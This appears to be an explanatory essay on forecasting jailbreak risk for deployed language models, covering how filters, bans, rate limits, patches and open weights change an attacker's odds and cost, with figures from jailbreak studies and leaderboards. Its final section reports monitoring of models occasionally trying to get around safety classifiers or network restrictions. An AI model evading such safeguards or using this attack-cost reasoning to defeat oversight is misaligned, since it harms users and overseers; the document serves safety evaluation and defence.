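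Newer models lose much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of science questions, most of them in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the test, lost 33.1% on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with the most time to think lost 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under one automated attack. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks making the answers much worse.

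The questions were multiple choice, which is easier than writing a complete plan. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task for an AI agent, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. For each jailbreak and set of questions, Zhu and colleagues reported the best result from ten ways of asking. An attacker without an answer key would find it harder to pick the best way, so real attackers may lose somewhat more.

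These experiments measure how much disguising a request, often with a cipher, worsens the model's answers. Repeated sampling can work without a disguise, so it avoids that effect, but the harmful answers it finds may be unusual in other ways. An answer that appears once in 10,000 samples could be as accurate as the model's ordinary work, or it could result from several unlikely draws that also made the text less coherent. A researcher could test this with the method of Nikolić and colleagues by training a model to refuse questions with known answers, sampling each question thousands of times, and grading the rare responses that were not refusals.

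An accurate answer may still add little to what an attacker already knows. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an attacker could have got the same help from another source, such as an internet search. To measure the difference, a tester would have to compare people who use the model with people who have only the other sources. For some harms, such as harassment, the text itself does the damage, so its accuracy and novelty hardly matter.

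## How the deployed system changes the odds

A harmful answer that a tester gets from the model alone might never reach a user of the released product. Developers usually filter the model's inputs and outputs, limit how fast customers can send queries, keep logs, close accounts and fix the jailbreaks they learn about. OpenAI, for example, combines trained refusals with system-level classifiers, offline detection and action against attackers. Some of these measures lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, and others reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make.

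### Filters

An input filter reads the query before the model answers, and an output filter reads the answer before the user sees it. With both in place, the chance that a query x delivers a harmful answer is

d(x) = p(x) · u(x) · v(x)

where p is the elicitation probability on the bare model, u is the chance that the input filter lets the query through, and v is the share of the query's harmful answers that the output filter misses.

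Input and output filters can have very different effects on the worst query. Suppose 1,000 queries each work 1% of the time on the bare model. An output filter that randomly misses one harmful answer in 100 lowers every query's rate to 0.01%. An input filter usually gives the same verdict on the same text, so if it lets through ten of the 1,000 queries, those ten still work 1% of the time and the rest never do. The average falls a hundredfold in both cases, but only the output filter lowers the worst query's rate. To forecast the deployed maximum, a developer therefore has to sample the whole system rather than multiply the bare model's maximum by a filter's average miss rate.

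A filter can also change which model answers. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5's classifiers send requests about hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. An attacker who gets a harmful answer from the older model gets weaker help than a test of Fable 5 without the classifiers would suggest.

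Attempts may not be independent either. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra can refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. If an attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer flags the account after 100 attempts and the rate then drops to 0.01%, the chance over the same 1,000 attempts is 17%. A tester who samples every output from a fresh, unflagged account would miss this drop.

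### Bans

Let θ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and b the chance that it gets the account banned, and assume that no attempt does both. The account succeeds on attempt i only if the i − 1 attempts before it led to neither, so its chance of ever succeeding is

Σᵢ (1 − θ − b)^(i−1) · θ = θ/(θ + b)

With θ = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, this is 0.0001/0.0101, or about 1%. The table shows how the ban limits what one account can gain from repeated attempts.

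| Attempts planned | Chance of success with bans | Chance of success without bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% |

The average account lasts 99 attempts. An attacker who keeps opening new ones needs about 101 accounts and 10,000 attempts per success. That is the same number of attempts as without bans, so bans only add the price and trouble of opening about 100 more accounts.

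Bans are much less effective against a reliable query. At the same ban rate, a query that works 1% of the time succeeds before the ban in half of all accounts, and one that works 30% of the time does so in 97%. This makes worst-query risk more important for a hosted model. ASR@10,000 is of little use for judging an attacker whose accounts last 99 attempts, but an attacker with a 30% query needs only three or four attempts.

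The calculation assumes that attackers don't cooperate. If 1,000 people each use one account, about ten will succeed, and any of them can share the answer or the query that produced it. A group that coordinates 100 accounts has a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the developer can tell from its logs that the accounts belong together, it can close them all at once.

The calculation also assumes that a ban takes effect immediately, but offline detection works after the user has received the answer. Rate limits are most useful when detection is slow. If the developer reviews accounts once a day, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts a day has a 9.5% chance of success before the first review. A rate limit of 100 attempts a day would reduce that to 1%.

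A developer can't raise the ban rate without also banning more ordinary customers. If a detector closed an account for one in every 10,000 harmless messages, a customer who sent 20 such messages a day would have about an even chance of losing their account within a year.

### Patches

Patching a strong query leaves the next-best one available. In the worked example for the Gumbel-tail method, the forecast maximum was 0.26 for a million queries and 0.13 for 100,000. About ten in a million queries would exceed 0.13, so a developer who blocked exactly those ten would halve the maximum. Halving it again would mean blocking about 40 more. Patching is more effective when a fix covers a whole type of query, since that can remove the upper part of the tail at once.

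A fix also has to work in the next release. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. By contrast, *Security Stress Test* (2026), from FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

Better resistance to jailbreaks in one domain can hide worse resistance in another. Timm and colleagues found that the ten universal jailbreaks an expert had assembled for biology no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A forecast made for one version may therefore be too high for some requests to the next version and too low for others.

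### Downloadable weights

These controls don't apply to someone who runs the model on their own computer. The developer has no account to ban and no logs to read, so the only limit on attempts is the cost of computing. At a success rate of 0.0001, an attacker needs 10,000 outputs on average. If each output has 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $1 to generate, the total is $5, plus the work of finding the successful one. The right-hand column of the ban table applies to this attacker, and the success rate may be higher because the filters are gone.

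Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But an attacker with the weights may not need a jailbreak. AISI notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that anyone can remove the safeguards from a released open-weight model, and the developer can't recall it. A low forecast for the best query therefore doesn't show that such a model is safe from misuse, because the attacker can change the model instead of the query. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public, performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks used to test hacking skills.

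Downloaded weights also change the number of queries, n, that a forecast has to cover. For a hosted model, n can be the number of queries made before the next patch, but for downloaded weights it has to include every attempt anyone will ever make, because a query that works on a copy today will always work on that copy.

Some comparisons between models include this difference. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to imitate what a motivated attacker would face. This is the right comparison for someone worried about misuse, but it doesn't show which model refuses better on its own.

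### Cost as a measure of strength

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures how hard it is to find a strong query, which an elicitation probability does not show. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues assembled 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and tried 1,000 random combinations on four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

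They estimated the cost in two ways. The headline figure is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The other estimate imagines an attacker who needs only one and tries combinations in random order:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

The attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Each remaining combination gets 95 more attempts, for a total of 103, which is enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. If one combination in ten passes the first test, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination. If one in 50 is universal and each attempt costs ten cents, the search takes 875 attempts on average and costs $87.50. The redundancy factor raises this cost when the successes are near-copies of one another, since a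 model with ten versions of one weakness is harder to break than one with ten separate weaknesses.

| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 |
| Average spending per universal jailbreak | $58 | $278 |
| Cost of finding one, with the short test first | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
| Cost of finding one, without the short test | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 |

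The ranges in the lower rows cover four domains. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none in any domain, even among 500 further combinations that an expert put together.

FAR.AI's finding that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300 therefore depends on using the headline average. For an attacker who needs one jailbreak, the estimated cost of breaking Gemini in its weakest domain was slightly more than $300. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also states that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, which seems inconsistent with the technical report's empty result for biology. The ranking is more reliable than the prices, because Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, when Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their estimate.

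For Claude and GPT, which no attack broke, the published figure is a lower bound of about $14,200. Zero successes in 1,000 random combinations rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 combinations on average, though a lucky one could succeed on the first. The bound is the same for every model and both kinds of attacker, even though prices and the number of attempts should differ, so it reflects the limit of the test more than the actual figure for either model.

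The estimate also assumes that attackers draw from the same source as the tester. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because they were too expensive to run across the full set. They also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The price covers only the queries. The first stage of the test alone sent 60,000 harmful attempts to each model. Even the 875 attempts in the example would get about nine of an ordinary attacker's accounts banned at a ban rate of 1% per attempt, and the formula has no term for those lost accounts.

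One result supports using random sampling to find where a model is weak. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, the average success of random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random sampling greatly underestimated how many strong attacks an expert could build, but it ranked the pairs by weakness in nearly the same order. This may not hold for the robust models, where neither approach found a universal jailbreak.

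Timm and colleagues also used repeated sampling, sending each request ten times without a jailbreak and counting it as answered if any output was harmful. Nearly all the chemical and explosives requests went unanswered. But ten harmless outputs only rule out harmful-output rates above about 26% for a given request, so this was more a check on the requests than a search for rare failures.

The prices should not be assumed to hold for the newer models that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released since July. FAR.AI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and reported a success rate instead of a search cost.

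### Attempts, hours and dollars

Developers and government testers use different units, which makes their results hard to combine. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every answer that wasn't a refusal counted as a success, and these were single-attempt rates, the attack success rate against Astra after ten independent attempts at each request could be anywhere from 8.5% to 59%. Gray Swan's single-attempt rates also don't determine the success rate after repeated attempts.

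Anthropic has published results by number of attempts, though for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives success rates near 0.1% for one attempt and 4.8% for 100 (6.1% with extended thinking). If the single-attempt rate were exactly 0.1% in every scenario, the rate after 100 attempts would be 9.5%, so either the successes cluster in certain scenarios or the single-attempt rate is well below 0.1%.

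The same summary reports results for the model and the deployed system separately. In a test of web browsing, attackers breached one of 148 environments without the extra safeguards and none with them. The result with safeguards is encouraging, but 148 environments without a breach only rule out a breach rate above about 2%.

AISI measures how long skilled people need to jailbreak a model. Davies reports that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models in half a year, and that the testers eventually broke every system. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. If an expert made one independent attempt a minute, seven hours would mean 420 attempts and a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt. But experts learn as they go, so this conversion is a poor guide to what a script would achieve. Effort is probably better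 measured in hours for an attacker who has to invent a method, and in attempts for one who already has a method.

Test conditions also differ from deployment. When AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it prototypes and internal policies and switched off some mitigations and enforcement. This makes it easier to find a fault in one layer, but a success under those conditions does not show how often an attack would get through the full system with bans in force.

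Industry may produce a shared scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to rate jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. The proposal resembles the scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Elicitation probability would mainly inform the rating for ease of deployment, since an attack that works one time in 1,000 is harder to use than one that works every time.

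### Watching the maximum in live traffic

Jones and colleagues propose that developers update the forecast with live queries. The highest elicitation probability so far can then also show how close the model is to producing a harmful behaviour.

The maximum usually rises as queries accumulate, so a rise alone is not a warning. At 10,000 relevant queries a day, the worked Gumbel-tail forecast would give a maximum of about 0.13 after ten days and 0.26 after 100, with no change in the attackers or the model. The developer should be alerted when the maximum is well above the forecast for that number of queries. The developer could also compare the maximums of equal batches, such as each day's 10,000 queries, which should stay roughly level if nothing has changed.

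The chance of a harmful answer depends on what came before it, so the developer would have to store whole conversations and resample them with the same instructions and settings.

Resampling the bare model gives the developer an earlier warning, because a filter may still stop a query that has begun to work on that model. Resampling the complete system gives a better estimate of present danger. Tracking both would show how much protection depends on the filters alone.

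It is unclear whether any developer tracks this maximum. Two of Anthropic's system cards give monitoring figures, but these cover the model's own conduct while it carries out tasks, not users' jailbreaks. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to reach a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic gives the same upper limit for unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1. A share of completions also can't show how reliably the best query works.
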